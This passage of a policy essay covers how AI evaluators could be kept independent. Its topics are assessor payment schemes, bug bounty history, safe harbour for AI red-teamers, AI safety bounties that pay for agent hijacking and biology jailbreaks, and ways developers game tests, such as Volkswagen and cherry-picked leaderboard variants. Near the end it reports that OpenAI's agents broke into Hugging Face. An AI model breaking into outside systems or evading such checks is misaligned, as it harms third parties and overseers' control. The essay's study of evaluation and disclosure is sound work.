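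The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit assessors and assign them to audits. This is close to the Gujarat design, with accreditation added. Accreditation would keep out unqualified firms, but it would also decide who gets the business. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance, asked who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO*, a piece about the White House accord.

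Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they answer to politicians. The Federation's proposal has the government oversee private assessors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Political pressure could also reach a clearinghouse through whoever appoints its leaders. An institute can also help without doing every assessment, for example by designing a test that assigned assessors then run. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares tests developed by governments, contractors, grant-funded outsiders and AI companies.

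Using several assessors makes it harder to suppress a finding, provided they don't all face the same pressure. Suppose each of two assessors has a 30% chance of softening a serious finding. If their reasons are unrelated, both will soften it only 9% of the time. If both fear losing the same donor or the same developer's access, both could soften it close to 30% of the time. A developer that wants credible results should pick assessors with different funders as well as different expertise.

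A developer that takes part voluntarily can still withdraw under any arrangement in the table. The pooled fund and the clearinghouse do the most to reduce bias from how assessors are chosen and paid, but both need some protection for an assessor whose report leads the developer to withdraw.

### What an honest report costs Larkfield's assessor

Suppose an assessor finds a serious flaw during Larkfield's on-site review. The assessor charges $1 million a review and hopes to do three more, one each year. If Larkfield does the hiring, the assessor has a 90% chance of getting that work after a clean report and a 20% chance after reporting the flaw. If a pooled fund does the hiring, the chance is 90% either way. Under both arrangements, someone may repeat the assessor's work, and an assessor caught hiding a flaw loses all three reviews.

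| Terms | Expected future income if it reports the flaw | If it hides the flaw | Which pays better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield hires, no repeat checks | $0.6 million | $2.7 million | Hiding |
| Larkfield hires, 20% chance of being caught | $0.6 million | $2.16 million | Hiding |
| Fund assigns and pays, no repeat checks | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | Neither |
| Fund assigns and pays, 20% chance of being caught | $2.7 million | $2.16 million | Reporting |

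When Larkfield does the hiring, an honest report costs the assessor $2.1 million. Repeat checks alone would make honesty more profitable only if they caught a hidden flaw more than 78% of the time. The fund removes the penalty for honesty, but without repeat checks it gives the assessor no reason to work hard. If a careful review cost $300,000 more than a superficial one, the assessor could save that money and miss the flaw without lying. With a 20% chance of being caught, the assessor would lose an average of $540,000 by missing the flaw, which is more than it would save by skipping the careful review.

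This assumes that Larkfield stays in the fund. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it leaves after an adverse report, and the assessor can find no other work because there are so few developers. Reporting the flaw is then worth only $1.35 million, and hiding it once again pays more. In a larger market, the fund could send the assessor to another company, but in AI it may have to guarantee the assessor's fees for the full three years and collect Larkfield's contributions for that period in advance. Larkfield could still end the access, but that would neither save it money nor reduce the assessor's fees.

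The guarantee should cover only dismissals that follow an honest report. The fund would still need the power to drop an assessor for poor work, and Larkfield should be able to complain about an assessor that leaked secrets or ignored the agreed scope. The fund's board should decide such complaints and publish its reasons whenever it replaces an assessor mid-term.

The way the fund charges Larkfield can also affect its choice of interface. With the two-week cap on delay, the on-site review was worth $6 million to Larkfield and black-box testing $5 million. A $1 million fee charged only for the on-site review would make the two options equally valuable. A contribution based on capital spending avoids this, because Larkfield would owe the same amount whichever interface it chose. At a rate of 0.05%, a company investing $2 billion a year in AI would pay $1 million.

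The fund cannot match the salary Larkfield might offer one of the assessor's staff. Its contract could bar staff from discussing jobs with Larkfield during a review and for a year afterwards, with Larkfield bound by the same rule. This would put off some good candidates, who may see assessment work as a route to a better-paid job, so the fund would probably have to pay more.

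## Rewarding outsiders who report flaws: the record of bug bounties

Guaranteed fees would make it safer for an assessor to report a flaw but would not add many people to the search. METR has six people inside Anthropic, while anyone with an account might come across a flaw in Claude. Many software companies recruit such people through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under stated rules. The company doesn't choose these people in advance, and it pays them only if they find something.

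Bounty hunters usually have only black-box access, so they are most useful for testing claims about a released product. For example, when Larkfield claims that its model rarely writes attack code, a bounty hunter may know a method of getting it to do so that is not on the assessor's agreed list.

### From lawsuits to rewards

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw in commercial software could tell the company and hope for a repair. The company had little reason to hurry, since its customers didn't know about the flaw. Some finders therefore published the full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which embarrassed companies into acting but also alerted criminals to the flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how this practice developed into responsible disclosure, in which the finder gives the company time to fix the flaw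 before publishing the details.

Some companies responded with legal threats or lawsuits. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened SnoSoft, a small group of security researchers, under US copyright law after code that exploited one of its operating systems appeared online. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, who had just demonstrated a flaw in its routers at a conference. These responses did not fix the flaws, and they gave anyone who later found another flaw a reason to avoid the company.

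In 1995, Netscape offered money for reports of serious flaws in a test version of its web browser. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) describes this offer as the forerunner of later bounties. The reward gave people who found flaws a reason to tell the company first. Few companies copied Netscape at the time, probably because they were still getting reports for free.

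From 2002, brokers paid for flaws. The security company iDefense bought them from finders, warned its own customers and passed the details to the software's maker for free. By 2009, anyone who reported a valuable flaw without being paid was giving up money they could have made by selling it. That March, three well-known researchers, Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov, launched a protest under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". They objected that companies paid employees and consultants to find flaws but expected outsiders to do the same work for nothing.

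Google began paying outsiders to report flaws in 2010, first in its Chrome browser and later that year in its websites. Testing a website, unlike testing a browser, means probing somebody else's computers, so Google had to offer permission as well as money. Microsoft held out until June 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways around the defences in Windows and smaller sums for flaws in a test version of Internet Explorer. Finders had been holding back browser flaws until the finished product came out, because brokers did not buy flaws in test versions. Paying during the test period therefore got Microsoft earlier reports without bidding against brokers.

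The Pentagon announced its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in March 2016. More than 1,400 people registered, and they reported 138 valid flaws in its public websites for about $75,000 in rewards. After that, companies had a harder time arguing that inviting hackers was reckless.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors that "good-faith security research should not be charged". *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition of good faith, which requires researchers to avoid harming anyone and to use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. The policy removed much of the fear of prosecution, but companies can still sue researchers.

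### What the bounties cost and found

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of bounties for two web browsers.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | About $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |
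| How payment worked | Usually small, with a chance of a large reward | Fixed |

The rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, according to Network Computing, while one developer on a browser security team would have cost around $500 a day. Each company therefore got about a quarter of its patched flaws for roughly the cost of one developer. This seems like good value, although the figures leave out the cost of the staff who check the reports, and the companies might have found some of the flaws anyway.

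Chrome paid much less per flaw, but Firefox had far more flaws of critical severity, so the table does not show that Chrome's payment method was better. Both programmes paid a large number of people, most of whom had earned only one reward, and hunting for flaws did not usually pay as well as a full-time job.

Maillart and colleagues found a similar pattern in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Within a single programme, rewards rose as a hunter found more flaws, but the chance of finding another fell faster. On their fitted curve, the expected payoff from a hunter's *k*th find is proportional to *k*^−0.45, so a tenth find is worth about 35% as much as a first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff is proportional to *k*^0.19, which makes a tenth find worth about 55% more than a first. Hunters therefore do better by switching programmes,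 and each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

Programmes with twice as many hunters produced about 2.1 times as many finds. Recruiting more people might not have the same effect, since software with many flaws may attract more hunters. By the tenth week, the typical programme's fitted weekly rate of discovery had fallen to about 40% of the first week's, although the rate stayed fairly steady in some programmes, including Twitter's.

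Maillart and colleagues recommend that bug bounty programs prioritize recruiting newcomers over retaining proven hunters, and that they draw attention to major software updates. An AI developer could follow this advice by raising its rewards for a few weeks after each new model is released and inviting people who had not tested the previous one.

### Whether publication speeds repairs

A reward encourages people to report a flaw to the company, but it does not make the company fix it. People who find flaws therefore often set a deadline, usually 90 days, after which they will publish the details.

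*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly companies released patches (software repairs) with and without public disclosure of the flaw. It estimated that disclosure made a company almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, raising a company's daily chance of releasing a patch from 2% to 5% would cut customers' average wait from 50 days to 20.

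Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, re-plotted their data and questioned whether publicity makes companies act faster at all. A simple plot can mislead, because the flaws that became public may have differed from the others in severity or in who made the software. The disagreement is still a reason to treat the estimate as rough.

It is also an estimate of the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is only a threat to publish. A company that expects publication on day 90 has a reason to finish the fix by day 89, so a deadline can produce some of the benefit of publication without exposing customers. A finder who never carries out the threat will eventually lose this leverage.

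### The parts of a working programme

The history of these disputes explains most of the terms in a modern bounty:

| Term | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A fixed contact point | Finders know whom to tell, and the company cannot claim that nobody told it |
| A stated scope | Hunters know which systems they may test and which flaws earn money |
| Safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who investigate in good faith under stated rules | Hunters can report a flaw without fear of punishment |
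| A disclosure deadline | The company cannot postpone the repair indefinitely |
| Payment by severity | Hunters spend more of their time on dangerous flaws |

Safe harbour can be worth more than a generous reward. Suppose a hunter thinks there is a 30% chance of finding a flaw in Larkfield's model that would earn $5,000. The search would take $1,000 worth of time, and there is a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the hunter $200,000. The expected reward is $1,500 and the expected cost is $3,000, including $2,000 from the risk of a lawsuit, so the search isn't worthwhile.

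Larkfield would have to offer at least $10,000 to attract this hunter with money alone. If a safe harbour instead cut the chance of a lawsuit to 0.1%, the hunter's average loss would fall to $1,200, leaving them $300 ahead with the original bounty. Larkfield gives up almost nothing by making this promise if it never meant to sue people who followed the rules.

### Silence and disputes over scope

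A company can misuse a bounty program to hide a breach. In late 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty program and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The public did not learn of the breach until November 2017, and a jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

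When a bounty's scope is unclear, an honest report can lead to a legal dispute. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, found that the drone maker DJI had left keys to its servers exposed online. DJI had just announced a bounty without publishing detailed rules, so Finisterre asked whether the servers were included. DJI said they were and offered him $30,000, but the two sides could not agree on legal protection for Finisterre or on what he could say publicly. During the dispute, DJI's lawyers raised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Finisterre gave up the money and published his account.

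Both companies were judging reports about themselves. A drafter can reduce this problem by having an outside panel decide disputes over scope and severity, and by ending the duty of secrecy when the flaw is fixed or the deadline passes. No clause should stop a finder from telling regulators about a breach.

### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it much easier to write a report that looks serious. One of the first well-known bounties to close as a result was run by curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other products rely on. According to the Linux news site LWN, project leader Daniel Stenberg first asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming did not stop enough of them. curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

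An example with invented numbers shows why such measures struggle. Suppose a valid report earns $500. A hunter who spends a day's work, worth $200, on a report needs at least a 40% chance of being right to break even. If an AI system can write the report for $1, a 0.2% chance is enough. If each report costs the project $100 to check, its checking cost per valid report rises from $250 to $50,000 at those break-even rates.

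In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all with some help from AI, and about 15–16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was receiving more than one report a day. At that rate, the team has to read six or seven long reports to find each real vulnerability, and fix about one a week.

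Ending the payments may have driven away people who were only after money. But developers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, which pays for reports of flaws, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools therefore probably explain much of it.

Google still has a problem with worthless reports. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google promised an update in early 2027, and its other bounties continue. SecurityWeek reports that some of Google's individual rewards may fall in 2026, but that Google expects to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

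Valid reports can also overwhelm a programme. The Internet Bug Bounty, which several software companies funded jointly, had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to discovery and 20% to repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that it paused payouts in 2026, when HackerOne said that the balance between finding and fixing had to change. The pause also ended rewards at Node.js, a volunteer project that had relied on the fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says that the project would still accept reports but had no budget of its own for rewards. Heise's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also suspended payments.

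In June 2026, Apple kept its bug-bounty rewards but limited how many reports each researcher could have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Researchers who reach the limit reportedly wait 30 days before filing again, though they can ask for a higher limit. The limit gives them a reason to submit their best findings first, provided they cannot easily open a second account.

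A refundable deposit would have a similar effect. Suppose the AI user in the invented example also had to pay $50, which the project returned only if the report was valid. Sending the report would then be profitable only if its chance of being right were above about 9%, which would cap the project's checking cost at around $1,100 per valid report. A deposit might deter honest newcomers and people with little money, so the project should also return it for careful reports that turn out to be wrong.

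### How AI flaws differ

A conventional security flaw, such as one that lets a stranger read a private file, is often easy to recognise, but people may disagree about whether an AI model's answer is harmful or whether the information in it was already easy to find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop on these problems, quotes several specialists on how far software security methods apply to AI. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argued that AI is harder to test because its behaviour is probabilistic and the cause of a harm can be hard to find. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, thought that finding AI flaws was very similar to finding software flaws.

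Both are right about some flaws. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that a flaw may be in the model or in the ordinary software around it. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Existing bounties can handle such ordinary software flaws with few changes.

Reproducing a flaw in a model is harder. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time will usually fail if a reviewer tries it once. But an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries it on 1,000 people will succeed against about 100 of them. A reviewer who repeats the test 30 times has about a 96% chance of seeing the flaw. So a report should state how many attempts the finder made and how many worked, and the developer should repeat the test often enough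 to check the claimed rate.

Repairs to models are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty line, but a developer that trains a model to refuse one request may find that the model still complies when the request is reworded. The training may also make the model refuse legitimate requests. A flaw should therefore count as fixed when new variations of the attack succeed less often than an agreed rate.

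A flaw may also affect many companies. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the workshop that security testers have established rules about whom to tell and when, but AI researchers don't. For instance, if the flaw is in a model that other businesses use through an API, it is unclear whether the finder should tell only the developer or those businesses too. If the same attack works on several developers' models, a finder who publishes it once the first company has fixed its model exposes the others.

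Rewards can also be too small when several companies share a flaw. Suppose a flaw would cost each of five developers $40,000. Finding it is worth up to $200,000 to them together, but no single developer has a reason to pay more than $40,000. A joint fund could offer more, though the collapse of Node.js' bounty shows the danger of relying on a fund without guaranteed income.

At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a framework called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes automated checks of reports, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for AI.

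### Safe harbour and flaw reporting for AI

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI developers' rules discouraged research that the developers publicly welcomed. The terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited much of what researchers do to find safety flaws. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran security bounties, but any safe harbours they offered were mostly limited to traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

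To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. For an academic whose other projects depend on the same account, losing access may be a greater deterrent than the small chance of a lawsuit.

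Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy, and waive any terms of service that prohibited their work. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. It would also offer an independently reviewed research programme and a transparent appeals process, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

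In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law.

Malicious users could claim to be researchers. The legal promise can handle this because a court can decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules, but the technical promise is harder to keep because a developer has to decide about a suspicious account immediately. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers get an independent appeal. Advance approval makes sense for hazardous subjects such as biology. Appeals are better for everything else, because advance approval would exclude the casual finders who make bounties productive.

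The evidence for the scale of the problem is limited. It comes largely from informal discussions among the researchers behind the paper and their colleagues, who acknowledge that this leaves out anyone too worried to start such research. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, and generating certain images is illegal in some places even for a test.

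In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a reporting system for AI flaws, including harms that are not security problems. Finders would use a standard report form and follow common rules, and developers would run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. The centre would address Carlini's problem of whom to tell, but it would need very good security because it would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in many products.

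### The AI bounties of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that its security bounty did not cover. It includes attacks in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent, if they work at least half of the time. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its safeguards should block, unless OpenAI runs a private campaign for them. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

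*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on a forum for effective altruists, compares these with the bounties at Anthropic and Google:

| Bounty | Open to | Pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | The public | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Jailbreaks that work across a set of dangerous biology questions | $50,000 |
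| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants and invited experts | New jailbreaks that work across many dangerous questions | $35,000 |
| Google, AI products | The public | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of users' data, theft of models | $20,000 |

The post criticises OpenAI's 50% rule as far too strict, and the arithmetic above supports this for any attack that can be repeated easily. A better rule would base the reward on expected harm, which depends on the success rate, the number of people exposed and the damage in each case.

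OpenAI's safety bounty had paid for only six reports when the post appeared, and recent rewards averaged $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities through its security bounty since April 2023. The forum author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the safety bounty or that OpenAI accepts too few reports. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish its decisions on individual reports.

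Google had a more encouraging result at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where bug hunters filed more than 70 reports on its AI products and earned over $400,000, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about $5,700 per report filed. Google chose the participants and concentrated their work into a short event, so an open bounty is unlikely to produce the same rate.

The largest rewards are for jailbreaks in biology, where applicants must show relevant experience. Anthropic's current biology bounty also requires a confidentiality agreement, as OpenAI's earlier one did. Keeping the method secret is reasonable, since publishing it could help someone build a weapon. But neither company needs to keep secret that someone found a jailbreak, when they reported it, or whether the developer has fixed it. A finder should be free to publish those facts after 90 days, much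 as contracted assessors can disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions.

Anthropic's earlier bounties also gave hunters access at a useful time. In 2024, it let invited hunters test a safety system before deployment and offered up to $15,000 for each new jailbreak of the kind it sought. Finding a weakness at that stage delays a release instead of exposing customers, which is why Microsoft's bounty for a test version worked well. In May 2025, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced that Anthropic would also accept reports of jailbreaks circulating on social media, so people could report flaws the company had missed even if they hadn't discovered them themselves.

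Larkfield could combine these approaches. It would need one public address for every kind of flaw, and the same safe harbour for reporters whether or not their reports earned money. It would pay for reports of ordinary security flaws and harmful actions by agents according to the expected harm. It would accept reports about biology or attack code from anyone, not only approved applicants, and send them to a small vetted team. An outside panel would settle disputes. Every three months, Larkfield would publish how many reports it had received, how many it had accepted and how many of the flaws it had fixed.

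Staff time would probably cost more than the rewards. If Larkfield received 100 reports a month and each took three hours to check, checking alone would require about two full-time reviewers. If its engineers could repair only five flaws a month, a larger reward would lengthen the queue without making the model safer, and Larkfield would do more good by spending the money on repairs.

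## Making honest cooperation pay better than gaming the test

Bounties pay outsiders to find flaws, but a developer often knows about a flaw first and can make it harder to find. Let *G* be what the developer gains by cheating, *s* the chance that someone catches it, and *L* what it then loses. Cheating does not pay if:

*s* × *L* ≥ *G*

This generalizes the honesty condition. In the first invented example, *G* was 4 and *L* was 10, so gaming the test was no better than honesty if the chance of detection was at least 40%.

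Suppose Larkfield discovers a flaw shortly before an assessment and could gain $40 million by hiding it, about what a four-week delay would cost. If the assessor has a 20% chance of finding out, getting caught has to cost Larkfield at least $200 million to deter it. Raising the chance to 50% cuts that to $80 million.

Much of the loss can come from customers and readers. Suppose customers who relied on the clean report would cancel contracts worth $50 million, and nobody would believe Larkfield's next three on-site reviews, each of which would have earned trust worth $12 million. Larkfield would lose $86 million even without a fine, which is enough to deter gaming at a 50% chance of detection but $114 million short at 20%. A statutory fine could fill the gap. A drafter who cannot impose fines has to raise the chance of detection to about 47%.

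### Ways to keep the letter of the contract

If a contract is loosely worded, a developer can do all of the following without breaking it:

| Method | What Larkfield might do | Term that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a favourable version | Submit a cautious model and sell a bolder one | Random checks on the product that customers use |
| Training towards the test | Train the model on questions much like the assessor's | New questions for each assessment |
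| Testing many variants | Test 27 versions and report the best score | A published count of versions tested, with every score |
| Withholding records | Supply every file the assessor names and mention no others | A signed statement that the list of files is complete |
| Running down the clock | Answer each question on the last permitted day | An end date that moves back when answers are late |

Delaying answers works because a fixed-length assessment ends even if the assessor is still waiting for them. A six-week assessment has 30 working days. If Larkfield takes five working days to answer each of six questions, and each question depends on the previous answer, the last answer arrives on the final day. A release date puts similar pressure on the assessor. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to avoid this by assessing companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release a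 model.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel engine is the best-known case of a company gaming a safety test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* describes how its engineers began designing the engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants. When they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, they wrote software to recognise the official test.

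Volkswagen's software could recognize an emissions test because the government had published the test's exact driving pattern. The software compared that pattern with signals such as steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During a test, the car kept its pollution controls fully on. On the road, it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

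Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring three cars' emissions on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, yet both emitted half the limit or less in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit on the road but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly route.

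A nonprofit funded the project to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run cleanly, not to look for fraud. The award was small, at about $69,000 according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

Volkswagen then stalled for over 18 months, as its staff gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent mechanical problems. Its engineers admitted the truth in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests.

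Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties came to $4.3 billion, on top of settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, for a total of about $34,000 per car. If Volkswagen had expected even a 10% chance of losing that much, cheating would have been worthwhile only if it gained the company more than $3,400 per car. Its engineers and managers probably expected a much lower chance of detection, a much smaller penalty, or both. They had some reason to, since Volkswagen had settled an earlier case over test-cheating devices for $120,000 in 1974, according to Carder and colleagues. A penalty deters only people who expect it, so drafters should write the consequences of cheating into the contract.

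### Reporting the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by scores calculated from user votes. Each user asks a question and votes for the better of two answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model there and withheld the weaker scores. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, or 43 counting its image-reading models.

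To see how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Several team members work for Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

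The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical note, objects that the simulation's assumed spread of scores determined its result. It also says the simulation mixed luck with the real differences in quality that a leaderboard is supposed to reveal. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes produced a gain of about 11 points.

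A rough calculation supports the operator on the size of the effect. If margins of error are like those of the identical copies, chance alone moves a score by about 10 points in a typical test. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points above its true score on average. Quadrupling the votes would halve that advantage, and fresh votes after release would reduce it further.

LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. A developer that tested 10 would avoid the label and still get about three-quarters of the advantage of testing 27.

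Luck is only part of the complaint. Willison thought the operator had avoided the main point, that developers could pick their best score and quietly drop the others. The version that scores well may also differ from the one released. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the Llama 4 model that reached second place may have been a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the public one.

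Choosing the best result is more dangerous in a safety test because no new votes come in to correct that result. In Larkfield's attack-code test, a model exactly at the claimed limit has a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 attempts by luck. If Larkfield tested 27 versions at that limit, it would have a 75% chance that at least one passed.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. An assessor should also retest the chosen version with new questions. If that version passed the first time only by luck, it would have a 5% chance of passing again, no matter how many other variants Larkfield had tried.

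### Checks that a developer cannot prepare for

Volkswagen's software depended on a predictable test. Regulators announced that they would screen cars for such software a week after formally accusing the company, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Carder and colleagues suggested testing with "surprise" driving patterns or patterns that change periodically. One of the settlements required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the type of equipment that had caught it.

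Random checks help an AI assessor in the same way. Suppose the contract allows three unannounced checks a year on Larkfield's live product, each with a 20% chance of exposing the hidden flaw. Together, they have a 49% chance of exposing it, so the loss needed to deter Larkfield falls from $200 million to $82 million, which is less than the $86 million in contracts and trust it would lose if caught.

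The three checks have to differ, since a model that gets past one would probably get past a copy of it. They can combine methods described earlier, such as using cryptographic proof to show which model is answering and having a second assessor repeat some of the tests.

Next, the assessor can compare what the developer says privately with what it says publicly, as METR did when it read Anthropic's risk report with and without the redactions. The assessor can also compare the developer's answers with its statements to customers and investors, which takes little extra work because those documents already exist. If Larkfield tells the assessor that its monitoring covers 60% of internal use but tells customers that it covers everything, at least one statement needs correcting.

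Test results can also differ from records of real use, as they did for Volkswagen's cars. If Larkfield's model wrote attack code once in 1,000 attempts during the test but once in 100 attempts by real attackers, the assessor should investigate. The cause could be innocent, because real attackers may know better methods.

### What employees know

Hiding a flaw usually requires several people to keep quiet. Suppose ten Larkfield employees know about it, and each has a 10% chance of telling an assessor who asks in private. The chance that at least one does is 65%. If a manager sits in on the interviews and cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one tells the assessor falls to about 10%.

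The assessor can also ask the company whether anyone has already complained. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR asked whether any employees had blown the whistle on the report or the documents it relied on. A company could lie, but its answer would be on record.

A signed attestation, in which a named executive confirms specific facts, serves the same purpose. At Larkfield, the executive could confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, that the list of tested variants is complete and that staff withheld no relevant records. If one of these statements proves false, the company cannot say that the assessor never asked. Volkswagen's false statements made its position worse, because it pleaded guilty to importing cars under them as well as to the original fraud.

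Attestations can also expose honest mistakes, because executives who have to sign them will usually ask their staff to check first. METR's checklist exposed such mistakes at Anthropic.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Employees will speak openly only if they expect to keep their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute that followed is about the line between helping an assessor and leaking.

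OpenAI said an investigation found that the three people it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to keep secret.

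The researchers disagreed in a public letter and in their own posts. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation and said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

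Both accounts can be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can still share more than the rules allow. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

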